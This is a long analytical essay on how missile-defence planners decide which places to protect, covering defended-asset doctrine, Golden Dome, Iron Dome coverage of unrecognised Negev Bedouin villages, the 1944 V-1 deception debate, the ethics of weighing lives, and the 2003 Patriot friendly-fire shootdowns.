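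The order also depends on how the staff combines the three scores. If the staff multiplies them, which is closer to calculating expected harm, the order is power station, airbase, port, town. Doubling every criticality score then doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, so a commander who asked for more emphasis on the mission might not notice that the change had no effect.

Doctrine also allows for defending places that matter for other reasons. The Joint Chiefs have a category of "high-value geopolitical assets", which includes places whose loss could destabilise a coalition or give the enemy a propaganda victory. An older U.S. Army handbook mentions political, religious, ethnic and historical assets, but reserves the decision to include them for "the highest levels" because protecting them may not directly help military operations. The Joint Chiefs give an example list for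 each of three phases of a campaign, and population centres appear in all three, though their rank varies. The staff is also supposed to consider the host nation, but the published procedure has no step for its local officials or residents to approve the list.

### What happens to assets below the cut

The joint commander also sets a level of protection for each asset, meaning the probability that it will escape damage serious enough to affect the mission. For ballistic missile defence, the U.S. Army manual has levels from 0, "no active defense; accept risk", to 4, in which two layers of interceptors let almost no missiles through. Planners learn more from these levels than from a ranking alone, but the levels do not determine how to trade one asset against another when the defence cannot achieve them all.

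Planners who cannot provide the required levels can ask for more units. The Secretary of Defense divides missile-defence forces among the regional commands each year, so a port in one region may drop off the defended list because another region needs the battery that protects it.

Assets without enough active defence must rely more on passive defence, which includes warnings, reinforced buildings, camouflage, dispersal and spare equipment. When an asset cannot be defended adequately, the air defence commander should also recommend attacking the enemy's launchers. Planners may group assets so that one battery covers several, and a place that is not on the list may gain some protection from being next to one that is.

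These measures suit military units better than towns, which cannot move or hide. Town residents depend mainly on sirens and shelters. The Joint Chiefs tell the air defence commander to set up procedures, where applicable, for passing warnings to the host nation's authorities. Even for military units, dispersal can create gaps in protection. Air University's *No Base Is Safe* warns that when the Air Force spreads its aircraft across more bases, the Army's mobile defences may never arrive at the same places.

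Public doctrine does not settle whether a battery with interceptors to spare would engage a missile heading for a nearby unlisted town. The Army defines threat evaluation partly as predicting the impact point "upon the defended asset", which suggests that an unlisted town may not count at all. But the Joint Chiefs write that crews should normally have permission to engage cruise and ballistic missiles as soon as they detect them. The answer probably depends on local orders and on how the software treats an impact point outside every defended area.

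### When a crew may fire

The defended list identifies what a crew should protect, and the rules of engagement determine when the crew may fire. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders can add others for a particular mission. Units always keep the right to defend themselves.

Within those rules, the air defence commander sets a weapons control status, which can differ between areas and between aircraft and ballistic missiles:

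- Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or when a proper authority orders it.
- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under weapons free, they may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

Choosing a status involves judging which error is worse. Under weapons free, a crew could fire at the silent aircraft in the earlier IFF example if the rules of engagement allowed. A commander who permits this is acting as if a leak were at least five times as bad as a false engagement. Doctrine allows the status to vary by place, and the Joint Chiefs mention declaring weapons free around key government infrastructure while stricter rules apply elsewhere.

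How much "weapons tight" protects aircraft depends on what counts as hostile. Positive identification relies on evidence such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or a known point of origin. Procedural identification relies on whether the aircraft follows the airspace rules, such as keeping to its assigned route and height. If it breaks them and nobody can identify it positively, crews may assume it is hostile, so a lost pilot could become a permitted target even under weapons tight. Crews can also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, a method the Joint Chiefs compare to "guilt by association".

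The air defence commander draws up the identification criteria, and the joint commander approves them. The Joint Chiefs write that in a large attack that might include nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it may be necessary to accept less certain identification and a greater risk of friendly fire so that fewer attackers get through. This is consistent with the firing threshold F / (F + L), because a more destructive weapon makes a leak worse, so the commander should accept weaker evidence. But the doctrine gives no figure for how weak the evidence may be.

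Some systems, including Patriot, can identify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs say this saves time when there are many tracks, but warn that it can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy misidentified as friendly.

The authority to engage is separate from the authority to identify. In the Joint Chiefs' example, the smallest short-range units may decide to engage drones and cruise missiles, and missile batteries may decide to engage ballistic missiles, but a sector commander or someone higher normally decides whether to engage enemy aircraft. This is probably because an aircraft, unlike a ballistic missile, may have friendly forces or civilians aboard. The authority to use the ground-based interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles comes from the President.

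Headquarters can also require a unit to ask permission for each engagement, or let it fire and step in only when necessary. These arrangements resemble having a human in the loop and on the loop, except that officers are supervising a crew instead of a machine. If a unit loses all contact with headquarters, its own commander takes over under the existing rules.

### How many interceptors to fire

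Besides shoot-look-shoot, the Army manual describes three methods of fire. In a ripple, a crew fires two or more interceptors at set intervals, and in a salvo it fires two almost together from different launchers. Against a heavy attack, it may use "shoot-new target-shoot", firing once at a threat and moving on to the next without waiting for the result.

Firing doctrine is the Army's term for how units apply these methods. It depends on the priority of the asset under attack and on the number of interceptors compared with the number of attackers. In the manual's example, the design goal is to let through less than 10 per cent of the threats. If each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, meeting that goal in a single round of firing takes two interceptors for each missile.

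That can leave places with lower priority undefended. Suppose ten missiles are heading for an airbase and ten for a town, and the crew has 20 interceptors and time for only one round of firing. If it fires one interceptor at each missile, an average of two missiles get through to each place. If it meets the 10 per cent goal for the airbase first, it uses all its interceptors there. An average of 0.4 missiles then reach the airbase, 1.6 fewer than with an even split, and all ten reach the town, eight more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a hit on the airbase would be, which neither the ranking nor the 10 per cent goal specifies.

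The Joint Chiefs also want firing doctrine to set stock thresholds below which different procedures apply. For instance, a commander might order two interceptors per incoming missile when stocks are high and one when they are low. An asset could then stay on the defended list but receive weaker protection.

Doctrine can also favour one type of threat over another. If a particular interceptor is scarce, the Joint Chiefs suggest using fighters against aircraft and saving the interceptor for ballistic missiles. This is close to discriminatory interception, because whether a threat gets a scarce interceptor depends partly on what type of weapon it is. Planners must also consider where debris will fall and how built-up that area is, but the 2017 publication does not specify how much risk to people on the ground is acceptable.

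### The list of places for the American missile shield

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. The White House order, *The Iron Dome for America*, told the Secretary of Defense to submit a ranked list of places to "progressively defend" against a countervalue attack by nuclear-armed enemies. A countervalue attack is aimed at cities and industry rather than weapons. "Progressively" implies that protection would come in stages, so the list would affect which Americans were protected first.

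The Pentagon does not appear to have published the list. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, gave the first public account of its priorities in September 2026. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, will use existing systems against a surprise attack on national decision-makers and an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage, due by 2035, will add newer technology. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) likewise says the first stage aims to deter a strike intended to kill American leaders, or a limited attack by a rogue nation.

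This ranks kinds of attack, although the order required a ranking of places. Defending decision-makers presumably means giving priority to Washington and the main command centres. A rogue nation could aim a small attack at any city, and the announcement does not specify whether every city would get the same protection. It also does not specify which cities would be defended first in a large Russian or Chinese attack, when interceptors would be scarcest and the ranking would matter most.

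The budget suggests that the programme will have to make such choices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein has given a figure of $185 billion over ten. He says that outside estimates misunderstand the design. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon has refused to give the budget office the briefings it requested, so Congress's analysts cannot easily check whether the lower figure reflects a cheaper design or protection for fewer places.

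A bill that Representative Keith Self introduced in October 2026 would require the Pentagon to update both of its asset lists. According to The Korea Times' *US bill calls for updating list of critical Golden Dome missile defense* (2026), the defended list would rank assets by importance, vulnerability to missile attack and the defensive resources available. These criteria are close to existing doctrine. The critical list would gain Golden Dome's own sensors, interceptors, ground stations and command centres. There is a good military case for this, because a defence that loses its radars can protect very little else. But this equipment would score very highly on criticality and would compete with cities for interceptors.

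## Disputes over people left unprotected

Militaries keep their lists of defended places secret, so people seldom find out that their homes have been left off. Bedouin villagers in Israel's Negev desert suspected from press reports that theirs had been, and have twice asked the country's High Court to make the state protect them. Londoners in 1944 had no chance to challenge a plan to make German flying bombs land on a less crowded part of the city, because ministers argued over it in private.

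### The Negev villages and Iron Dome's map

About 35 Bedouin villages in the Negev have no legal status. New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected* explains that Israel tried to settle the Bedouin in seven planned towns, and that many families went back to land they had used before the state was founded in 1948. Estimates of the villages' population range from 80,000 to 120,000. Residents cannot get building permits, and many live in shacks.

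In July 2014, during a war between Israel and Hamas, a rocket from Gaza badly injured two sisters in one of the villages. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) petitioned the High Court for portable shelters and other protection. It cited media reports that Iron Dome did not intercept rockets heading for the villages. Three days later a rocket killed Auda al-Wadj, aged 32, and wounded four of his relatives, including his three-month-old daughter. The court ruled the next day, 20 July.

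According to ACRI's *High Court of Justice Refuses to Intervene in Lack of Protection* (2014), the three judges accepted that the state has a supreme duty to protect its citizens' lives, but found nothing wrong with its decision not to send shelters. The defence ministry had given them no data on how Iron Dome operated, but they believed that the military used it on practical grounds, with "no weight given to the appearance or absence of any settlements" on maps.

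Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Iron Dome's design, which relies on a map of defended assets. The judges may have meant planning maps, which show the villages that are legal. A military could count houses from aerial photographs and ignore their legal status. But the dispute was about whether Israel's military had done so, and the judges could have asked to see the entries for a few villages in confidence. Instead, they asked for a response within 30 days on longer-term protection.

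The case lasted almost three years. The Home Front Command, the military body responsible for civil defence, offered better warnings, training and leaflets, and said it would consider placing Iron Dome to cover the villages if necessary. The court dismissed the petition in March 2017. The judges compared protection to a blanket that exposes one area when pulled over another, according to ACRI's *Providing Protection for the Unrecognized Bedouin Villages in the Negev* (2021). They noted that the period was relatively calm, and told the authorities to reconsider, with equality in mind, if the threat changed.

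The blanket is a fair comparison for shelters and Iron Dome batteries, which can be in only one place at a time. It works less well for the map, because once a village is within range of a battery, marking it as inhabited uses up interceptors only when a rocket is about to hit it. *צורך אקוטי ודחוף במיגון בכפרים הבדואים* (2023), a position paper by the Regional Council of Unrecognized Villages on the need for shelters, puts the villages' share of rocket launches at about 1 per cent. In the eight days of fighting in November 2012, that would have been about 15 of 1,506 rockets.

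Rockets fell on the unrecognised villages again in May 2021, and several organisations asked the defence minister, Benny Gantz, to have Iron Dome treat the villages as populated. Gantz told parliament that the system already covered every "continuous cluster of buildings", including those in unrecognised villages. He did not say how close together houses must stand to form a cluster, so it remained unclear whether scattered homes were covered.

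In October 2023 the Ministry for Social Equality announced that Iron Dome now classed the whole area of the villages as "populated" instead of "open". The lawyer Lital Piller reports the announcement in *פערי המיגון ביישובים הערביים* (פילר, 2025), a review of protection in Arab communities. It is the best public evidence that the petitioners had been at least partly right, because the land would not have needed reclassifying if the system had already treated it as populated. However, the ministry does not run Iron Dome, and New Lines Magazine found that the military has not given a clear answer when asked directly about the villages. A spokesman for the villages' council said residents see serious efforts to intercept missiles only around the Nevatim airbase and the city of Beersheba.

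### Deaths, shelters and the second petition

The reclassification came after the deadliest day for the Negev Bedouin, 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked southern Israel. Counts of the Bedouin killed by rockets that day conflict. The Negev Coexistence Forum's *Lack of protection against missiles and rockets in the unrecognized villages* (2023) names seven, six of them children. Piller gives 20 killed, 17 of them from unrecognised villages, and attributes all the deaths to rockets. The lower figure is more likely, because the State Comptroller of Israel's audit of shelters, *מיגון ומקלוט ברשויות המקומיות* (2026), puts civilian deaths from all rocket and missile fire from the south at no fewer than 20 over more than a year, and the Forum names several victims who were not Bedouin. Piller's total may include people Hamas gunmen shot.

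The villages' council says that its residents made up 33 per cent of those killed by rockets but only about 1.5 per cent of the population. If so, their death rate was roughly 32 times that of everyone else. The council's figure is 2,200 times because it also divides by the villages' small share of launches, which gives a risk per rocket, not per person. With so few deaths, the ratio is very uncertain. It is also weak evidence about Iron Dome's map, since Hamas fired thousands of rockets that day and some would have got through anyway. At least three of the seven people on the Forum's list lived in places that the same paper counts as recognised.

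Flimsy houses and a lack of shelters may explain much of the difference. The State Comptroller's 2025 summary of the audit found that about 165,000 Negev Bedouin living in unregulated buildings had no shelters before the war. By January 2025 the authorities had installed about 135 portable shelters and 64 roofless enclosures with walls of earth-filled baskets. Charities added more, including IsraAid, which eventually got official permission to put concrete shelters in some of the villages (NPR, 2024). Residents have also dug their own, but according to New Lines Magazine the state has demolished some of these as illegal structures.

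Many villages also have no sirens. The Home Front Command told the State Comptroller that sirens need a proper electricity supply and substantial public buildings, and that thieves had taken some earlier ones. It also said there was "a difficulty in investing public resources" in a settlement without legal status, a reason the state did not openly give in the case of interception. The comptroller rejected the Home Front Command's argument and warned of a real risk to life.

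These gaps should affect the decision to intercept. The firing rule described earlier compares the expected harm from a rocket with the value of keeping the interceptor. A rocket heading for 600 people in shacks with no siren will probably kill more people than one heading for 600 with reinforced rooms and a minute's warning, so the people in shacks should come first. But if the map shows their village as open ground, the software calculates the harm as zero.

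Residents and seven organisations filed a second petition on 29 August 2024. According to ACRI (2024), the petition described some 85,000 people without sirens, Iron Dome coverage or any formal protection, ten months after the announcement that the system covered them all. The High Court dismissed the petition on 13 January 2025. According to Piller, the judges agreed that the state must protect its residents and that the war strengthened this duty, but held that how far the duty extends depends on security, public and budgetary considerations central to the authorities' discretion.

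Piller contrasts this with a 2007 ruling in which the same court told the state to protect every classroom in schools near Gaza, despite the cost. The contrast is troubling, but it does not prove that the judges cared less about Bedouin lives, because in the schools case the state had already taken on the job and the court asked only whether it was doing it reasonably. The judges also turned down residents of south Tel Aviv who asked for temporary shelters in January 2024. Medina's study of the court's rulings on the Gaza war, *המשפט הישראלי במלחמת עזה (2023-2025)* (2025), finds that the court avoided decisions of principle almost entirely. A court that defers this much is little help to anyone trying to find out what a secret map contains.

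### The V-1 deception

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft with an explosive warhead, in effect an early cruise missile. Germany began launching V-1s at London in June 1944 and asked its spies there where the bombs were landing, so its engineers could correct the range. Many of the spies were working for Britain.

Susanne Burri, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has reconstructed the argument from government files. The British thought the Germans were aiming at Charing Cross station in central London. The bombs tended to fall short, and after about ten days the average impact point was in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. True reports would have helped the Germans correct the error. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired a committee on home defence, proposed that the agents make it look as though the bombs were flying too far. The Germans would then shorten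 the range, moving the average impact point about six miles further south-east.

The false reports had to be believable even if the Germans checked them. R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence, realised that aerial photographs would show where bombs had fallen but not when. The agents could therefore report the true locations of bombs that had flown unusually far but give the times of bombs that had fallen short, as he explained in a memoir quoted in *Double cross*, a later study of Germany's V-2 rockets. The Germans would then conclude that the short ones had overshot.

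Officials estimated that the plan would save 2,200 lives a month compared with giving the Germans an accurate picture, and 1,600 compared with persuading them that they were on target. The military chiefs supported it, but ministers refused. They recorded that "it was not for the Government to authorise action" that would bring heavier casualties to parts of south London, and that their position would be indefensible if such a decision became public. Historical accounts usually name Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, as the leading opponent, and say he objected that the government had no right to decide that people in one district should die in place of people in another. The ministers instead told the agents' handlers to confuse the enemy.

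Evans and Delaney mapped where the bombs fell in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*. Of the 10,386 that Germany launched at Britain, 2,420 hit the London region. They were densest near the centre, with a bias to the south and east. Seven inner boroughs had more than four hits per square kilometre, and six of them were south of the Thames. The main reason for the plan was that the southern boroughs were less crowded, with about 6,800 people per square kilometre compared with 10,400 north of the river. A bomb landing at random on the north side would have come down among roughly 50 per cent more people.

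Evans and Delaney conclude that deception did not significantly change this pattern, and note that German missile officers denied having changed their aiming points. This is good evidence that nobody moved the bombs another six miles, but it doesn't show that the agents achieved nothing. The bombs were falling short before the agents sent any false reports, so reports that stopped the Germans from correcting the range would have left the pattern unchanged. Jones cited a captured German map that supports this possibility. Radio transmitters in a few V-1s had shown that the bombs were falling short, but whoever annotated the map dismissed those readings because they considered the agents so reliable.

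Claims that double agents changed where the V-2, which Germany fired at Britain from September 1944, landed look weaker. The chairman of the committee that ran the agents said they had helped push the average impact point east by about two miles a week in early 1945. *Double cross* grouped the recorded impacts statistically and found little or no effect. The Germans probably believed the agents, but about 13 per cent of the rockets aimed at a single point would have landed more than 20 kilometres away, so a small correction to the range made no measurable difference.

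### Saving the most people or giving each a fair chance

The ministers had to judge the plan by how many lives they expected it to save, whatever its actual effect would have been. The simplest argument for it is that fewer people would die. The American philosopher John Taurek challenged this kind of reasoning in a 1977 essay, *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He argued that each of the five would lose only their own life and nobody would suffer all five losses, so five deaths are not worse in some overall sense that the one person has to accept.

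The American philosophers Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon replied that a coin toss is fair if one person is in danger on each side. But if a second person is added to one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, they argued, that person's life has made no difference to the decision, although it's worth as much as the others. To give it any weight, the rescuer must save the two. Michael Otsuka objected that this argument works only by considering the two people's claims together, which Taurek rejected. Others have proposed a lottery in which each group's chance of being saved is proportional to its size.

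Suppose one rocket will kill all 100 people in a village and another will kill all 1,000 people in a town. The defence has one interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8.

| Way of choosing | Each villager's chance of survival | Each town resident's chance of survival | People saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend the larger place | 0 | 0.80 | 800 |
| Toss a coin | 0.40 | 0.40 | 440 |
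| Weighted lottery | 0.07 | 0.73 | 735 |

Someone who did not know which place they lived in would want the defence to protect the town, because that gives a randomly chosen person a 73 per cent chance of survival, compared with 40 per cent for the coin toss. Taurek similarly allowed that a public rescue service might owe people a policy of saving the most, because they could all have agreed to it in advance. This argument is strong when applied to interceptors, which taxpayers buy before anyone knows where rockets will fall. It is weaker for people who know that they live in the smaller place and will lose out every time. Over a long war, the weighted lottery would give the villagers some protection but save about 8 per cent fewer lives than always protecting the town.

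Neither Taurek's view nor that of his critics would justify treating the Negev villages as empty. Taurek would give their residents the same chance of protection as anyone else, and his critics would count each resident as one person. A defence violates both principles if it has enough interceptors but lets a rocket fall on a village because the map shows open ground.

### Diverting a threat and failing to stop it

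Morrison reportedly objected to causing deaths, and many people think it worse to steer a danger towards someone than to let it reach them. If the plan had worked, some residents of the outer suburbs would have died because of a British decision, and their families could have said so. After the ministers refused, a family whose house was bombed in central London would mostly have blamed the Germans.

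Burri considers a principle that forbids interfering with an attacker's plan when this would gravely endanger innocent people who would otherwise have been safe. She rejects it because it would rule out every defensive war. The principle doesn't explain the ministers' decision either, since confusing the Germans would also have made some bombs hit places they would otherwise have missed.

Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued over a similar case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody turns it onto a track where it will kill one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson at first defended a bystander who turns it, partly because the bystander only redirects an existing threat. In 2008 she changed her mind, arguing that a bystander who would not give up their own life to save the five has no right to make someone else do so. This argument counts against the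 V-1 plan, because the ministers worked in Westminster, close to the presumed aiming point, and were among the people the plan would have protected.

A government also has less excuse than a bystander for letting harm happen. A bystander may have no duty to stop a rocket, but the Israeli court has said repeatedly that the state has a duty to protect its residents' lives. An air force that leaves a village off its map without good reason has failed in that duty, even though Hamas fired the rocket. The distinction between diverting a rocket and not stopping it is also less clear if attackers learn which places are undefended and aim at them, as Karr's model of nationwide missile defence assumes they will.

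### What equal protection requires

Burri thinks equality best explains the ministers' unease. A government owes protection to all its people, and under the plan it would have knowingly made some of them bear most of the attack to make the rest safer. She still thinks the ministers gave equality too much weight. Redirecting the bombs promised to save far more lives, and confusing the Germans would still have left people unequally protected, only making it harder to predict which districts would suffer most.

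One reply is that unpredictability has some value because it works a little like a lottery, but this would have been a poor lottery because the bombs were already concentrated in the south-east. A reader commenting on Burri's article suggested that the ministers wanted to avoid blame, since voters could not hold them responsible for the deaths in any particular district if the enemy chose where the bombs fell. The ministers' remark about what would happen "if it came out" makes this plausible.

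Equal protection can mean giving people equal resources, exposing them to equal risk or giving their lives equal weight, and these often conflict. In the two-town example, a commander who valued both towns equally would still defend only the one facing a single missile. Israel's government used a similar argument in the first Negev case. It said in 2015 that some places facing greater danger had no portable shelters either, so the villages' lack of them did not show discrimination. This argument is reasonable if the authorities apply the same test everywhere. Iron Dome's response to a rocket heading for one of these villages should be compared with its response to one heading for a recognised village with the same number of people, similar houses and the same stock of interceptors.

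The government's other answer was that the villagers should move. Merav Michaeli, a member of parliament, said in 2014 that every official she asked about protection told her residents should go to legal settlements. People who build without a permit perhaps accept some risks, such as losing the building, but it is a much bigger step to say they accept being killed by a rocket the state could have stopped. Their children had no say in the decision. Justice Yoram Danziger wrote in the 2017 ruling that the state has a duty to protect people's lives whether or not it recognises the place where they live. The state does not build shelters in unauthorised Israeli outposts in the West Bank either, according to New Lines Magazine, but it does not stop the settlers there from building their own.

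### Who answers for falling debris

Interceptions that protect one place can also harm people in another. In April 2024, during an Iranian attack, a missile fragment hit seven-year-old Amina al-Hassouni in the head at her family's tin-roofed home in the unrecognised village of al-Fur'a. Piller reports that the village had no siren or shelter, and that the family had gone outside after hearing a faint alarm from the town of Arad. In March 2026, a fragment of an intercepted Iranian missile broke a doctor's leg in another village. Better interception will not protect people in thin-walled houses from falling fragments, and more interceptions overhead could increase the danger.

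The attacker bears most of the blame for such injuries, since nobody would have fired an interceptor without the attack. But the defender still chose to fire it. Iron Dome's operators will intercept above a populated area if they have to, and the people underneath have no say in the decision.

The American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) suggests a way to deal with these disputes. A crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had acted sensibly, but that the shipowner had to pay for the damage because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. By the same reasoning, a state can be right to intercept a missile over a village and still owe the villagers medical care, repairs and a shelter before the next attack.

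Making defenders pay could discourage them from defending, and fear of liability does affect people who provide protection. Standing Together, an Arab-Jewish movement that raises money for shelters in the Negev, told New Lines Magazine that it buys certified concrete ones partly to avoid liability for injuries, although trenches or sandbags could have protected more people for the same money. A crew with seconds to decide should not have to worry about a lawsuit. The state can avoid this by compensating the injured regardless of fault. Ministers and commanders should still answer for the rule that determines where interceptions happen, because they have time to think about who lives underneath.

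## The Patriot friendly-fire investigations of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two allied jets, killing the three people aboard. Investigators could question the crews and find out which criteria the computer had applied, so they learned far more about Patriot's rules than the Israeli judges learned about Iron Dome's map.

Two soldiers watch screens in a Patriot battery's control station. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. When Patriot entered service in 1984, he writes, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using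 it against ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because the missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step.

In 2003, too, Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. They fired at the two jets only because the system had classified each as a missile.

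### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem airbase in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. The jet had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew fired, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

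The computer classified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and a jet descending towards a runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was already one of the criteria, so it couldn't serve as an independent check on the classification.

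Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission.

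The battery also had no data link to show it the wider air picture, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew spoke to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery operated independently of headquarters, not that it fired without human involvement. By the ministry's account, the crew made the decision to fire. However, the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating procedures as "largely automatic", so the crew may have done little more than accept the computer's output.

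Official accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. Both could be right if they measure from different moments. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence.

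The board found that the Tornado's crew had followed the rules too, keeping to the published speeds and heights, but that the people who wrote those procedures hadn't allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), however, relayed reports that the jet had failed to return through the zone set aside for friendly aircraft.

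In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) looked for reasons higher in the chain of command. He used a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson to examine what should have kept the system safe at each level of command and why it failed to. He found that battalion headquarters could have read narrower criteria over the radio for the crew to type in, but did not. He also found that letting the battery work without a data link was a deliberate decision, made when the equipment was late and commanders wanted to protect the troops at Camp Doha from missiles.

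Commanders therefore accepted a greater risk of a false engagement to reduce the risk of a leak. McCarthy could not tell whether headquarters had considered the danger to friendly aircraft. If it had not, then nobody with authority had actually weighed the two errors against each other. (McCarthy worked mainly from the published British and American summaries, so some of his account of the commanders' reasoning is inference.)

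### The F-16 and the Navy F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot battery south of Najaf locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with an anti-radiation missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that it had identified the jet as hostile. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one.

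After the loss of the Tornado, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk on 2 April when a Patriot battery reported his jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings that US Central Command released. The battalion's command centre recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

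According to Central Command, the command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley (2017) instead writes that the officer directing the battle, the human on the loop, started the engagement by accident. The officer ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, gives a similar account in *Blue On Blue* (2004), based on Army sources. Hawley's version is more likely to be right, because his team had read the reports of the military inquiries and Riggs's sources also describe an order to ready the launchers.

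The crew had only seconds. Riggs reports that pressing a tab would have shown whether the target was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but that the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The screens then showed a destroyed missile, and the soldiers celebrated.

Accounts differ on what they had fired at. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley writes that the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. As the interceptor approached the predicted position, it switched on its seeker to search for a ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

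The difference affects how much IFF could have helped. The published findings mention no fault in White's IFF. If Hawley is right, even a perfect reply from the jet would not have removed the false track, because a ballistic missile never replies and the jet's reply would have belonged to a different object on the screen. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

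About 100 miles further south, another battery nearly shot down the jet that White was flying with. The jet's symbol on the battery's screen changed from unknown to ballistic missile, and the officers received an order to launch. They had more time than the crew at the front, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery at the front had lost contact with the command centre when 15 missiles appeared on its screen at once. Its officers had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believe those tracks were friendly aircraft.

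### What investigators found in common

One of the three shortfalls the Defense Science Board identified was in identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it properly. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive reported the same problem and added that transponders jammed when too many radars queried them at once. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, told the magazine that joint tests had exposed communication problems in identifying aircraft as far back as the early 1990s.

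Another was isolation. The board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, also records that Patriot sites in the region did not report anomalies to one another. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, according to an Army document that Riggs quotes, but Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never heard about them.

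Better communication links would probably have helped the Tornado, but the batteries that mistook the F/A-18 for a missile were in touch with each other and with their command centre, and the contact made things worse. Suppose each battery reports a false missile on one occasion in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will report the same one only once in a million occasions, so a matching report is strong evidence. If interference affects both radars at once, both batteries could report the same false missile almost once in 1,000 occasions, and the second report adds almost no evidence. Theodore Postol, an MIT scientist and longstanding critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries had picked up one another's radar signals. A report from a different kind of sensor, such as a radar plane, would have been stronger evidence than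 one from a second Patriot.

The board's third criticism was that Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. It wanted operators to have more control. The Army Research Laboratory had reached much the same conclusion in its Patriot Vigilance project, which began in 2004 after Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

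Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. It found that engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators without testing whether they could handle it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and the warnings did not reach the people who wrote the training courses. Hawley's 2007 paper describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training for relying on "rote drills" and considered the crews' standard too low for such a lethal weapon.

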